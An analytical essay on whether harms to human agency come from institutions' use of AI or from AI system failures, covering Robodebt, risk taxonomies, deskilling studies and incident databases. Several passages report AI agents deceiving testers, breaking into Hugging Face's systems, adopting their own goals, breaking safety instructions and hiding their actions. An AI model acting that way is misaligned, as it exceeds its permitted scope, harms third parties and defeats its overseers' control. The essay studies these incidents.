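Reviewers do best when they know the work and can form their own view. Green reports that people make better use of an algorithm if they must make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. This is only a partial remedy, because the medical experts made preliminary decisions and still gave up some correct answers.

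Overriding an algorithm should take an official no more effort than accepting its result. Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval only for overrides. This may prevent careless overrides, but it also gives a tired official a reason to let a doubtful result stand. Asking for brief reasons in both cases would remove that incentive.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study with clinicians, withholding the AI's uncertain predictions reduced the harm from automation bias, but the clinicians missed more cases that needed attention. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm. A benefits office that could wrongly stop someone's only income should weigh the two differently from one choosing which files to read first.

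Review doesn't help if the reviewer cannot change the result, as in Australian home care, or if the person affected doesn't know what to challenge. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear route to review, plain explanations of how automated decisions work, and publication of the rules so that independent experts can examine them.

Reviewing single cases can also leave a bad rule in place. The tribunal members who cancelled Robodebt debts understood the problem and had the authority to act, but each could help only the person who had appealed. Green therefore wants agencies, before they use an algorithm, to justify it publicly, provide evidence that any human oversight they propose will work, and obtain democratic approval. The Royal Commission recommended creating a body to audit automated decisions and publishing important tribunal rulings, which would make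 it harder for a department to continue a practice that tribunals had repeatedly ruled against. More than three years later, Anderson found that the health department had not implemented the commission's recommendations on transparency.

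## How can one tell where a threat comes from?

After a scheme like Robodebt goes wrong, somebody has to decide whether to repair the software, change the rules around it or replace the people in charge, and that decision depends on what caused the harm. Researchers have sorted the causes of AI harm in several ways. They mostly agree about the easy cases but disagree about unintended harms that somebody could have prevented.

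### Accidents, misuse and structure

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from machine learning systems, for instance when designers specify the wrong objective. By 2019 people commonly divided AI risks into accidents and misuse. Misuse occurs when people use AI unethically, for instance to fake a recording of a politician.

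Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm. They added a structural perspective, which covers the incentives and competition that make risky decisions likely. One of their examples is the European railway system before the First World War, whose interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Some scholars think this helped cause the war, although nobody misused the trains and they ran as intended.

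The fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018 shows what this perspective adds. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had deliberately switched off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project. More capable engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

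The misuse perspective suggests imagining that a malicious person had other motives or no access to the technology, while the accident perspective suggests imagining a more careful engineer. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that in many situations, changing one person's behaviour would leave the risk almost the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to know why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow.

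*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, sorts risks into four groups: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. The groups are meant to correspond to different kinds of remedy. For example, ordinary testing can greatly reduce mistakes, while each structural risk often needs its own approach. The company's strategy focuses on misuse and misalignment. An employer's scoring system that works as intended and breaks no rules would probably fall outside that focus, however much it restricts workers.

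*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, warns against treating structure as a separate category. Accidents and misuse can have structural causes too, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of AI risk is structural. In a later comment, the post's author suggested more simply that things go wrong because of incompetence, malintent or incentives, and often a mixture of all three. Robodebt had all three, if colluding to hide a scheme's lack of a legal basis counts as malintent. One could still label each harm by its main cause, but the author thought this would mostly add confusion, since it is unclear how much a cause must contribute to count as the main one.

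### Krueger's objection

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, asked other researchers to stop dividing risks into accidents and misuse without caveats. He was writing about existential risk ("x-risk"), the danger that AI destroys humanity, but his argument also applies to smaller harms. He argued that "accident" makes a disaster sound unpredictable and so excuses the people who built or deployed the system, while "misuse" suggests that someone malicious intended the outcome. Krueger expects a case between the two, where people deploy AI recklessly because they gain a lot personally and are willing to accept some risk to everyone.

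Several people replied that calling something an accident does not excuse anybody. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To Shah, "structural" sounds more like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or company was at fault. Krueger called this a good point but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers just need to be more careful, when incentives push them to be less careful.

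Another researcher, Steven Byrnes, wanted to keep the distinction between an AI that does what its designers intended and one that does something they never wanted. In his experience, newcomers often assume that warnings about AI must be about villains, and he wanted a way to correct them. But he agreed that some threats are neither accidents nor misuse. He imagined two countries that each use a powerful AI to win a war. Together the two systems kill everyone, though neither AI disobeyed and neither country was necessarily a bad actor. Krueger replied that it would be odd to say the designers intended this outcome. He suggested thinking of intentions as "incomplete specifications", since people never spell out everything they want to avoid.

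Part of this dispute is about the meaning of a word, and Krueger himself says that his main objection is to the pairing. A scale borrowed from law, which appears in a comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, leaves more room between the extremes:

- **Intent:** someone wanted the harm.
- **Oblique intent:** they knew it would be a side effect.
- **Recklessness:** they knew it might be.
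- **Negligence:** they should have known it might be.
- **Accident:** nobody could have expected them to know.

The scale also shows how responsibility can grow while a system stays the same. Once several tribunal members had rejected Robodebt's averaging, the department had good reason to know that other debts calculated that way might be wrong too.

### What existing frameworks blame

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected 1,725 descriptions of risks from 74 documents. They were able to classify 1,480 of them by cause, using three factors:

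- **Entity:** whether a human or an AI system causes the risk.
- **Intent:** whether the harm is an expected result of pursuing a goal.
- **Timing:** whether the risk arises before or after deployment.

The table shows the results for entity, overall and for some types of risk. The first row adds up to 101% because of rounding.

| Type of risk | AI | Human | Interaction or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
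| All classified risks | 42% | 38% | 21% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 74% | 8% | 18% |
| Loss of privacy | 60% | 26% | 14% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 11% | 72% | 17% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 24% | 26% | 50% |

These figures count the threats that authors list, not how often harm occurs or how serious it is. If an author lists ten kinds of malfunction and one kind of surveillance, malfunction gets ten entries and surveillance gets one, even if the surveillance affects far more people.

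The last row matters most for human agency. In half of these descriptions, the authors either blamed an interaction between people and AI or did not make clear what they blamed. The category combines the two, so the figure does not show how many blamed an interaction.

The most common combination of the three factors was intentional human action after deployment (18% of risks), followed by unintentional AI action after deployment (14%). These resemble misuse and accidents, but together make up only about a third of the total. This partly supports Krueger, although many of the remaining descriptions are just vague.

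The intention behind a risk labeled "intentional" can be the AI's. Of the risks about AI pursuing its own goals, 51% are classified as intentional acts by AI, even though the system's developers would not have wanted them.

Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could use training requirements for risks that come from human decisions and technical standards for those that come from AI. This may be too simple when an institution chose a bad rule. Training Robodebt's staff to apply averaging correctly, for example, would have produced the same debts.

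*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also sorts causes by competence, according to whether models succeed at something people do not want or fail at something they do want. This distinguishes a camera that tracks everyone accurately from one that identifies the wrong person, but it does not show whether a threat comes from an institution or from the system itself. The agent in AISI's July test was competent at deception, but neither its developer nor its tester wanted it to deceive.

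### How people judge causes

Most people who hear about an AI incident will probably judge its cause by intuition rather than with a taxonomy. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) studied these intuitions with a story in which a user gives an AI instructions and the AI hacks into bank accounts. Participants rated how much each party caused the losses, from 0 to 100.

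When the user ordered the hacking, participants gave the user 82 on average and the AI 62. When the user only asked for money and the AI chose to hack, the user got 51 and the AI 80. The user's lower score seems reasonable, since asking for money is much less bad than ordering a hack.

Other changes to the story affected the ratings in ways that are harder to justify. In one version, the AI had two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user still only asked for money, but the user's rating fell from 51 to 25. Adding a developer who had neglected safety tests also lowered the user's rating, while the AI's rating stayed about the same.

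These online experiments used British and American participants and one invented crime, so they may not predict how a court or the public would judge a real institution. But they give a reason to be careful with any account of a failure that names many components and suppliers, because the number of names alone may make the institution that used the system look less responsible.

### Tools and agents

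Carina Prunkl sorts cases by the role the system plays. A system is a tool if it serves an end that a person or institution has already chosen. It acts as an agent if it finds its own way to a goal, perhaps one its makers would dislike.

In an experiment published in 2014, researchers altered some Facebook users' feeds without their knowledge, so that they saw mostly positive or mostly negative posts from their friends. On average, those who saw more negative posts then shared more negative posts themselves. Prunkl calls this manipulation, because the researchers secretly influenced people by exploiting their empathy. The AI system let them do this on a large scale, but it was a tool, because the researchers had chosen both the aim and the method.

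In her second, imaginary example, two self-driving cars are on a narrow country lane where overtaking is unsafe. Adam, a nervous passenger in the front car, keeps using the brake, which also delays Beatrix in the car behind. But when her car gets very close, he does not brake because he is afraid it will hit him. Beatrix's car has the goal of reaching its destination safely and as fast as possible, so it might learn to tailgate. Adam would then be too frightened to use a brake that was there for his benefit. No programmer had planned this, and the system itself plays the role of an agent.

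YouTube's recommendation algorithm falls between institutional use and system failure. The company wanted to suggest relevant videos, but relevance is hard to measure, so it measured the time people spent on the platform instead. The algorithm learned to lead viewers to increasingly extreme and sensational videos. The programmers had not specified this and probably did not intend it. But Prunkl argues that the company tolerated it, because it had a commercial interest in keeping people watching.

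The other two examples are also mixed, as Prunkl herself points out. In each case people made some of the choices and the system made others.

| Example | What people chose | What the system worked out |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook experiment | To change users' moods by filtering posts | Which emotional posts to show each user |
| Self-driving car | To reach a destination quickly and safely | That tailgating stops the passenger ahead from braking |
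| YouTube | To maximise time on the platform | That extreme videos keep people watching |

Most AI systems that learn will fit this pattern, because people use them to avoid specifying every step. Even the boundary between the columns can be unclear. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behaviour. The function is part of the system, but its goal comes from the task people want done.

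Prunkl therefore uses the distinction to find remedies rather than to put each system in one category. A system that serves as a tool needs limits on who uses it and for what, and one that acts as an agent also needs technical safety work. Asking users for their consent might have made the Facebook experiment acceptable, but better software would not have. YouTube needed a better measure of relevance, and the company also had to be willing to give up some viewing time.

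### Two substitution tests

Two thought experiments can make it easier to tell where a threat comes from in a new case. They do not come from the literature, and nobody has checked whether different people would get the same results.

- **The intention test:** replace the system with one that does exactly what its deployer intended. Would the harm remain?
- **The institution test:** keep the system, including its faults, but give it to an institution that tells people about it, limits what staff may do with it and offers an appeal to someone who can change the result. Would the harm remain?

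The limits in the institution test must allow the basic use to continue. If they banned that use, the harm would disappear in almost every case and the test would be useless.

| Intention test | Institution test | Likely source of the harm | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm remains | Harm remains | The use itself, or pressures on many institutions | Ban or reduce the use, or set common rules |
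| Harm remains | Harm disappears | The way this institution uses the system | Add notice, limits and appeals |
| Harm disappears | Harm remains | The system's behaviour | Repair, contain or withdraw the system |
| Harm disappears | Harm disappears | A system error that the institution failed to catch | Fix either one, and preferably both |

The first two rows are indirect threats and the third is a direct system failure. The fourth also begins with a system failure, but the institution had a real chance to stop it. Four cases from earlier sections fall into different rows:

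- Accurate mass tracking belongs in the first row, because people who know that someone is recording their movements may avoid a protest even if the rules are fair.
- Robodebt belongs in the second, because the software averaged incomes as planned, but clear explanations, a ban on relying on averages alone and effective appeals would have prevented most of the harm.
- The AISI incident belongs in the third, because AISI wanted the agent to stay within the exercise, and offering the public notice and appeals would not have stopped it from attacking a stranger's project.
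- An arrest after a false face match belongs in the fourth, because either a correct match or a police force that insisted on independent evidence could have prevented it.

For the first row, *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI, recommends designing systems so that a hazard does not exist, which reduces the need for controls. For example, a city that never stores records of people's movements does not need a rule about who may search them.

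### Where the tests fail

The intention test assumes that the deployer had a clear intention. YouTube wanted relevant recommendations but set its algorithm to maximise viewing time. If the intention was relevance, the algorithm failed and a better one would remove the harm, but if it was viewing time, the algorithm worked very well. Similarly, the department behind Robodebt intended to average people's incomes, but it also said that it was recovering money people owed, and for that purpose averaging was a crude substitute for finding out what they had earned.

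One way around this is to look at the goal the deployer actually set and at what it did after learning about the effects. An effect that surprises everyone can count as a system failure. If the deployer finds out and carries on, it has accepted the effect, and the harm comes from the institution as well. On this approach, YouTube's problem began as a system failure and later became an institutional problem too. Robodebt was an institutional problem from the beginning, because averaging was part of the plan. But outsiders rarely know what an institution knew and when. In Robodebt's case, it took a Royal Commission to find out.

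The provider and the deployer may also have different intentions. Face search software can work as its provider intended and still match the wrong man, as may have happened to Robert Dillon. Judging a threat's source by the deployer's intention makes sense because the deployer decides what happens to the person. But this approach can hide a provider's poor decisions, such as making a similarity score look like a probability of guilt.

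The institution test depends on what counts as a limit. The AISI incident is in the third row because the test covers only limits on what staff may do. Network controls that kept the agent away from strangers would also have prevented the attack. If such controls count as limits, the incident moves to the fourth row, and AISI's precautions become part of the explanation.

Imagining a different institution in charge can also hide a wider problem. If a more cautious company had run Uber's road test, it might have left the emergency brake on and prevented that death, but competitors under the same pressure could still have taken similar risks. The thought experiment should therefore be repeated for the whole industry, which is the main lesson of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's avalanche example. Byrnes's example of two armies is even harder to classify, because the harm comes from two systems combined,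 each doing what its own side wants.

An imaginary institution is also likely to be better than any real one. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that organisations can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure, without negligence or malice. Robodebt, for example, had an appeals system that did not stop the averaging. If no available institution would apply the safeguards properly, a harm in the second row may need the same remedy as one in the first, which is to stop using the system that way.

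For mixed cases, a full investigation will be more useful than either test. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes one for hospitals, where staff already review patient deaths and complications. Reviewers trace how the risk developed instead of choosing whether to blame the AI or the clinician. They start with the patient's details and the AI's input, then follow the risk through the AI's output, how the screen presented it, the clinician's interpretation and the treatment. They also ask how anyone noticed the problem and how the hospital responded. They might recommend retraining the model, showing the sources behind its answers or no longer using it for certain patients.

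## Why are the two kinds of threat so often confused?

Much of the confusion comes from how people describe and classify the threats, before they look at any particular case. They use the same word for the independence of a person and of a machine, and they call for "human control" without saying which people should have it. Official reports on AI risk also put related harms in different chapters. There is also some evidence that people blame an organisation less for a decision when an algorithm made it.

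### One word for people and machines

Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls warned in 2019 that "the growth in artificial autonomy may undermine the flourishing of human autonomy". Some engineers wrote of a "transfer" of autonomy from people to machines as early as 1997. Both phrases suggest that autonomy is in fixed supply, so that somebody loses whatever autonomy a machine gains. If that were right, the way to protect people would be to make machines less autonomous, and it would hardly matter who used them.

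Prunkl argues in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the 'autonomy' of AI systems?* that an AI system's 'autonomy' does not necessarily reduce human autonomy. An AI system can distort someone's beliefs through personalised manipulation, or it can help a doctor overcome a bias in her diagnoses. Which it does depends on its design and on how people use it, and even a system that needs constant supervision could do either.

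For agency, Prunkl gives an example without any machines. Sarah is unusually busy, so she asks her friend John to do her grocery shopping and choose whatever he wants. John now makes decisions that Sarah used to make, but she has hardly given up her autonomy, because nobody forced her to ask him or to eat what he bought. Prunkl concludes that people can hand over a task without losing autonomy if they do so voluntarily and know what they are agreeing to. She thinks this applies almost unchanged when they hand it to an AI system.

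Sarah's choice looks less voluntary if she has no time to shop and has to ask John. Prunkl replies that depending on something is not in itself a loss of autonomy. Everyone depends on electricity and on other people, so if autonomy meant independence, hardly anyone would have it. Prunkl judges dependence by whether it is legitimate and morally defensible.

She does not say how to tell, and many real disputes are about this. It may help to ask who made it hard to refuse. If Sarah is busy because she has taken up the cello, her dependence on John results from her own choice. If her employer lengthened her shifts and then offered her a shopping app, the employer has reduced her choices, and it would have reduced them just as much by offering her John's help instead.

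Often the person affected has not delegated anything. Someone who delegates their food shopping eats what is bought, but when a bank delegates loan decisions to a program, the applicant lives with the result. The bank chose this arrangement without asking the applicant. The program also doesn't need much autonomy to do harm. Robodebt's software, which divided a person's yearly income by the number of fortnights, had almost none.

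Prunkl's argument is convincing, but a trade-off can be common without being inherent. She accepts that some AI systems are unpredictable and that risks to agency may become more pressing as autonomous systems spread. An agent that works unwatched for hours has more opportunities to do something nobody wanted, as AISI found in July. A machine's autonomy is therefore some guide to the danger of a direct system failure, but very little guide to the danger of an indirect threat. People who worry about "autonomy" and think only of the machine's will tend to overlook indirect threats.

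The word "autonomy" is still ambiguous. In a single report, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) uses it to describe AI agents that need less oversight, workers in good jobs, and countries with their own computing power.

### Which humans?

Three well-known European texts from 2018 and 2019 say that people should stay in control of AI, but each describes those people differently. The texts are a statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission; the ethics guidelines by the Commission's expert group on AI; and the paper by Floridi and Cowls.

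| Text | Who should have control | What they should control |
|---|---|---|
| European ethics group (2018) | Human beings in general, and users in particular | Whether, when and how to delegate to a system, and whether to stop it |
| EU expert group (2019) | People who interact with AI systems | Their own lives |
| Floridi and Cowls (2019) | "Humans" | Which decisions to delegate, and whether to take them back |

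The differences matter in a case like that of Benjamin Pinczewski, the hockey fan whom staff removed from Madison Square Garden. The company that runs the arena chose to delegate spotting lawyers to a program, and it could have taken the job back at any time. If the company's managers are the humans in question, Floridi and Cowls's condition was fully met. The EU expert group's wording helps Pinczewski only if being filmed by a camera counts as interacting with it. The ethics group's wording supports both sides, because the company was the user and could stop the system, but the group also wrote that such systems must not impair people's freedom to live by their own standards.

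Prunkl raises this problem in a footnote about Floridi and Cowls. She notes that their word "humans" could mean everybody, or only users, operators or citizens, and that each reading makes radically different demands on design or governance. An operator may need a stop button that works, while a citizen may need a right to refuse, or a vote on whether the police should have the system. A company that installs the button can truthfully say that humans are in control, even if citizens have no such right or vote.

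The same gap appears in writing on loss of control. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a study of the incident. In the study, the panel defines loss of control as a situation where humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. OpenAI had at least some control over its agents to lose, while Hugging Face never had any control over them.

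This definition suits the panel's purpose of studying agents that escape everyone's control. But readers can easily take it to mean that people are safe as long as some human is in charge. A government that can switch off its benefits software has not lost control of it, even if claimants have little say over it. Ministers could, for example, have stopped Robodebt on any day in the four years it ran.

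### Where official reports put each harm

Threats to human agency are scattered across the main official surveys of AI risk. The table shows where three of these surveys put some of the harms discussed so far. The three surveys are the AI Risk Repository by Slattery and colleagues, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio and colleagues, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* of July 2026.

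| | AI Risk Repository | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI escapes control** | AI system safety | Malfunctions | Security, systems and environment |
| **Surveillance** | Malicious actors and misuse | No section of its own | Human rights, information and democracy |
| **Lost skills, reliance on chatbots** | Human-computer interaction | Systemic risks | Culture, autonomy and child safety |

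The Repository's category "loss of human agency and autonomy" mixes decisions that people delegate with decisions that AI systems take from them. Half of the risks in this category come from an interaction between people and AI or have no clear cause, compared with about a fifth in the whole Repository. Many institutional threats are in other categories. Surveillance is under misuse, where the description includes "malicious surveillance", so a lawful police watchlist does not fit well there. Exploitative dependence of workers on their employers is under inequality and the quality of jobs.

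Slattery and colleagues built the Repository partly to deal with such confusion. They point out that "privacy" can refer to two very different things, a model not leaking personal details from its training data or a government not watching people. Fixing the leak does not stop the government from watching. Their categories reflect the documents they collected, so some of the confusion comes from the field itself.

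Prunkl was one of two lead writers of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and its chapter on autonomy uses her division into authenticity and agency. But the chapter's evidence is mostly about individuals' use of chatbots. One study of 666 people linked heavier use of AI tools to lower scores on a self-assessment of critical thinking. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Some studies associate heavy use of AI companions, which are chatbots designed for emotional relationships, with more loneliness, while others find less loneliness or no measurable effect. The chapter mentions in passing that AI influences institutions' decisions about people, and it contains almost nothing about employers or state surveillance.

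Bengio and colleagues cover only general-purpose AI, which leaves out a program that only matches faces. They also narrowed the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI's abilities and dropped privacy and bias, which the previous edition covered. They present the UN panel's work as a complement to their own. These limits are sensible for one report, but a minister who reads only the chapter called "Risks to human autonomy" could conclude that the danger comes mainly from people's own habits.

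The remedies in the chapter follow the same pattern. They include teaching people to use AI well and running "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether its staff trust AI too much. A course in using AI well would not have told Leah, the invented student with a Robodebt bill, how the department calculated her debt.

The UN panel gives institutions more attention. It reports that AI lets governments and businesses monitor whole populations, and that people often cannot get the information they need to challenge AI-assisted decisions. But it puts these findings under human rights, while the domain with "autonomy" in its title deals largely with neglected languages, children's safety and chatbots that people use for company or therapy.

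### Do doctors lose skills when they use AI?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports in its autonomy chapter that clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI fell by 6% after some months of working with it. In the original study, the fall was 6 percentage points, which is a relative fall of more than 6%.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The centres introduced AI software that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but used it only on certain days. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI.

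Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a drop of 6.0 percentage points, or about 21% of the original rate.

The study does not prove that the doctors' skills declined. The detection rate also depends on how many patients have adenomas, and the two groups of patients differed in age and sex. The fall persisted after the researchers adjusted for these differences, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks the groups probably differed in other ways too. She also notes that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which can affect the rate considerably. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only this study.

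A larger study has since looked for the effect and did not find it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. It counted the examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm. A polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma.

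| Doctors | What they looked for | Found before using AI | Found without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | Adenomas | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | Polyps of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | Polyps of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant, although a modest decline among the experienced doctors is within the margin of error. The two studies used different software and measures, and the Norwegian doctors stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors alternated between working with and without it. If the Polish result is real, regular days without the software were not enough to preserve the doctors' skill. Deskilling in colonoscopy is possible and deserves more research, but the Norwegian trial makes a large, general effect less likely.

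Deskilling is also easy to put in the wrong category. The software worked as intended. In 44 trials that Zhou cites, adenoma detection rose from 36.7% to 44.7% when doctors used such tools, so a clinic that always has the software may find more adenomas even if its doctors get worse without it. In Poland the centres decided when the software was on, and it started automatically, so a resulting loss of skill would be an indirect threat. Someone who lets a chatbot write all her letters at home may lose a skill in much the same way, but she decides for herself when to use it.

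Floridi and Cowls want people to be able to take back decisions they have delegated. In both cases, the loss of skill weakens this safeguard, because the right to take back a decision is of little use to someone who can no longer make it well.

### Less blame for the same decision

Suppose one company rejects qualified women because its hiring manager is prejudiced, and another rejects them because of its hiring algorithm. The women lose the same jobs in both cases, but people may react differently. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2023), Yochanan Bigman and colleagues found in eight studies that people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated. Participants were also less likely to hold the organisation responsible or to find it legally liable.

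This was mainly because participants did not think an algorithm had prejudiced motives. They are right about that, and a person who discriminates out of contempt also insults the victim. But a company with no prejudiced manager may still have been careless. It chose the algorithm, decided whether to test it and kept the results. Participants also gave companies less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality, so sympathy for business does not fully explain the effect.

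This pattern can make an institutional decision look like a technical fault. People who would ask why a company tolerated a prejudiced manager may ask only how to fix a biased program. Dong's Minecraft experiment is consistent with this, since a low rating hurt workers' sense of fairness less when it came from an AI manager.

The effect does not appear everywhere. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-Makers*, Adam Ozer, Philip Waggoner and Ryan Kennedy (2024) found no sign in two survey experiments that Americans blame a judge less for a bad decision if an algorithm had recommended it. One likely reason is that the judge still made the decision, whereas in the hiring studies the algorithm replaced the manager. An institution may therefore escape more blame when no identifiable person decides, which is also when the people affected have nobody to argue with.

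### Debates that ask different questions

People who warn about AI often concentrate on one source of danger. Some fear a superintelligence that nobody can control, and some of their critics call this a distraction from harms that are already happening. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined such arguments in *Why They Disagree* by using several language models to break down what guests said about AI on 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast* between 2018 and 2026.

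The models identified 1,943 conclusions and the premises behind each one, including some the speaker did not state. They sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, definitions, causal claims and values. The researchers then paired optimists with pessimists on three topics and looked for the premises where each pair first disagreed.

On existential risk, 40% of these basic disagreements were about causes and 26% were about forecasts. On jobs, 48% were about forecasts and 38% were about causes. Few were about current facts. Disagreements about values and definitions seemed to matter more on the third topic, whether AI companions are good for human relationships, but the sample was too small to be sure.

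Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence is uncontrollable, disagree about whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Both consider human extinction unacceptable, so their dispute is about what the machine will do and whether people can stop it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs but disagree about whether the gains will be widely shared and whether governments need to step in, which are questions about institutions.

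Yampolskiy's view of superintelligence and Dalio's view of jobs are compatible, so a person could agree with both. But a listener who hears both conversations called "the AI risk debate" may assume that the experts are disagreeing about the size of a single danger.

This is only indirect evidence that rival camps neglect one kind of threat, because Koçak and colleagues sorted speakers by optimism and pessimism and did not record whether they blamed systems or institutions. They also analysed only one podcast, whose guests lean towards science and technology. Surveillance was not among the three topics they compared.

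### Does the distinction itself mislead?

Researchers who take a sociotechnical view, studying a technology together with the people and organisations around it, can object that separating system failures from institutional threats is a mistake. An AI system's behaviour depends on who trained it and where they let it run, while an institution's choices depend on what its systems make easy. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge this about their own scheme, writing that many risks come from interactions between human decisions and AI behaviour rather than from either alone.

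The Hugging Face incident supports the objection because a single source can't fully explain it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It also raised the more serious concern that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio said the incident combined a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

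The distinction between the two kinds of threat can apply to the separate causes of an incident as well as to whole incidents, and those causes need different remedies. Better security might have kept the agents out of Hugging Face's systems, but it wouldn't have changed what they were trying to do, and they could then have tried it somewhere less secure. To change their aims, OpenAI would have to change how it trains them. Neither measure would help Pinczewski, who needed the arena's owner to take his name off a list.

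## Which threat is larger, now and in the long run?

Institutional use of AI has so far done more documented damage to people's agency than AI system failures have, mainly because one institution can apply the same bad rule to hundreds of thousands of people. It is much harder to say whether that will still be true in 20 years, because incident counts are a poor guide, expert estimates combine the two threats, and nobody has properly tested the main argument that people could lose control without any system failing.

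### What incident databases count

Several organisations collect public reports of harm from AI. The best-known collection, the AI Incident Database, held 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It grew by fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and by 362 in 2025, according to Stanford figures on the website Globaia.

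The AI Incident Database gives a main cause for 988 incidents. It lists AI for 699 (71%), a human for 281 (28%) and something else for eight. These labels don't measure whether system failures are more common than institutional threats. A fraudster who clones someone's voice counts as a human cause, although no institution is involved. When someone loses a job because of a flawed score, the person labelling the incident could reasonably blame either the software or the employer that relied on it.

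The share of incidents attributed to humans rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share caused intentionally, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's tracker, which uses the same database. Much of the rise may come from fake videos and scams, since systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of all reported incidents. The increase therefore doesn't show that employers and governments are behaving worse.

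The labels are also uncertain. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) explains that language models assign the tracker's labels because people can't keep up with the number of reports. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) adds that definitions of an incident differ, since some include harm that could have happened but didn't.

A newer project, *Whose Risks Count* (2026), merged three databases into a set of 1,901 incidents and recorded which organisations provided or deployed each system. The set is more useful for studying institutions, but it shows only who was involved. A company that deployed a faulty program and one that deployed a working program to spy on its staff would both count as deployers.

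### Harms that never reach a database

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters that a harm must pass through to be entered in an incident database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it. The report then has to reach the database, and the incident has to fit the database's definitions. Sudden, dramatic harms to vocal, well-resourced English speakers are the most likely to get through.

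Many indirect threats do not pass the second filter because the AI did not malfunction. Benjamin Pinczewski's removal from a hockey game made the news, but few people would report a warehouse scanner that correctly recorded a worker slowing down.

Differences at each filter multiply. Nobody knows the real percentages, but suppose a dramatic system failure has a 90% chance of passing each of the six filters, while a slow institutional harm has a 50% chance. About 53% of the failures would reach the database (0.9⁶), but only 1.6% of the institutional harms (0.5⁶). If the two were equally common, the database would contain about 34 failures for every institutional harm.

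Aviation has the same problem. NASA collects voluntary safety reports and warns that they cannot show how often problems occur or establish a reliable trend (*The Agent Incident Registry*, 2026).

Even a complete database would count incidents, not people. Robodebt would be one entry, and so would William Baude's deleted lecture notes.

Counting the people affected gives a rough but more useful picture of the present. Robodebt alone affected far more people than all the known attacks by AI agents described earlier. However, this comparison leaves out everyday errors. Chatbots often give people wrong information, and nobody knows how many decisions that has made worse.

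### What 272 experts expect by 2030

Forecasts can cover harms that have not happened yet. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw the group's ratings and anonymous reasoning and could change their answers. They rated the severity of only the risks they knew about, so 125 were eligible to rate misalignment and 80 to rate power centralisation (AI concentrating power and resources in a few hands).

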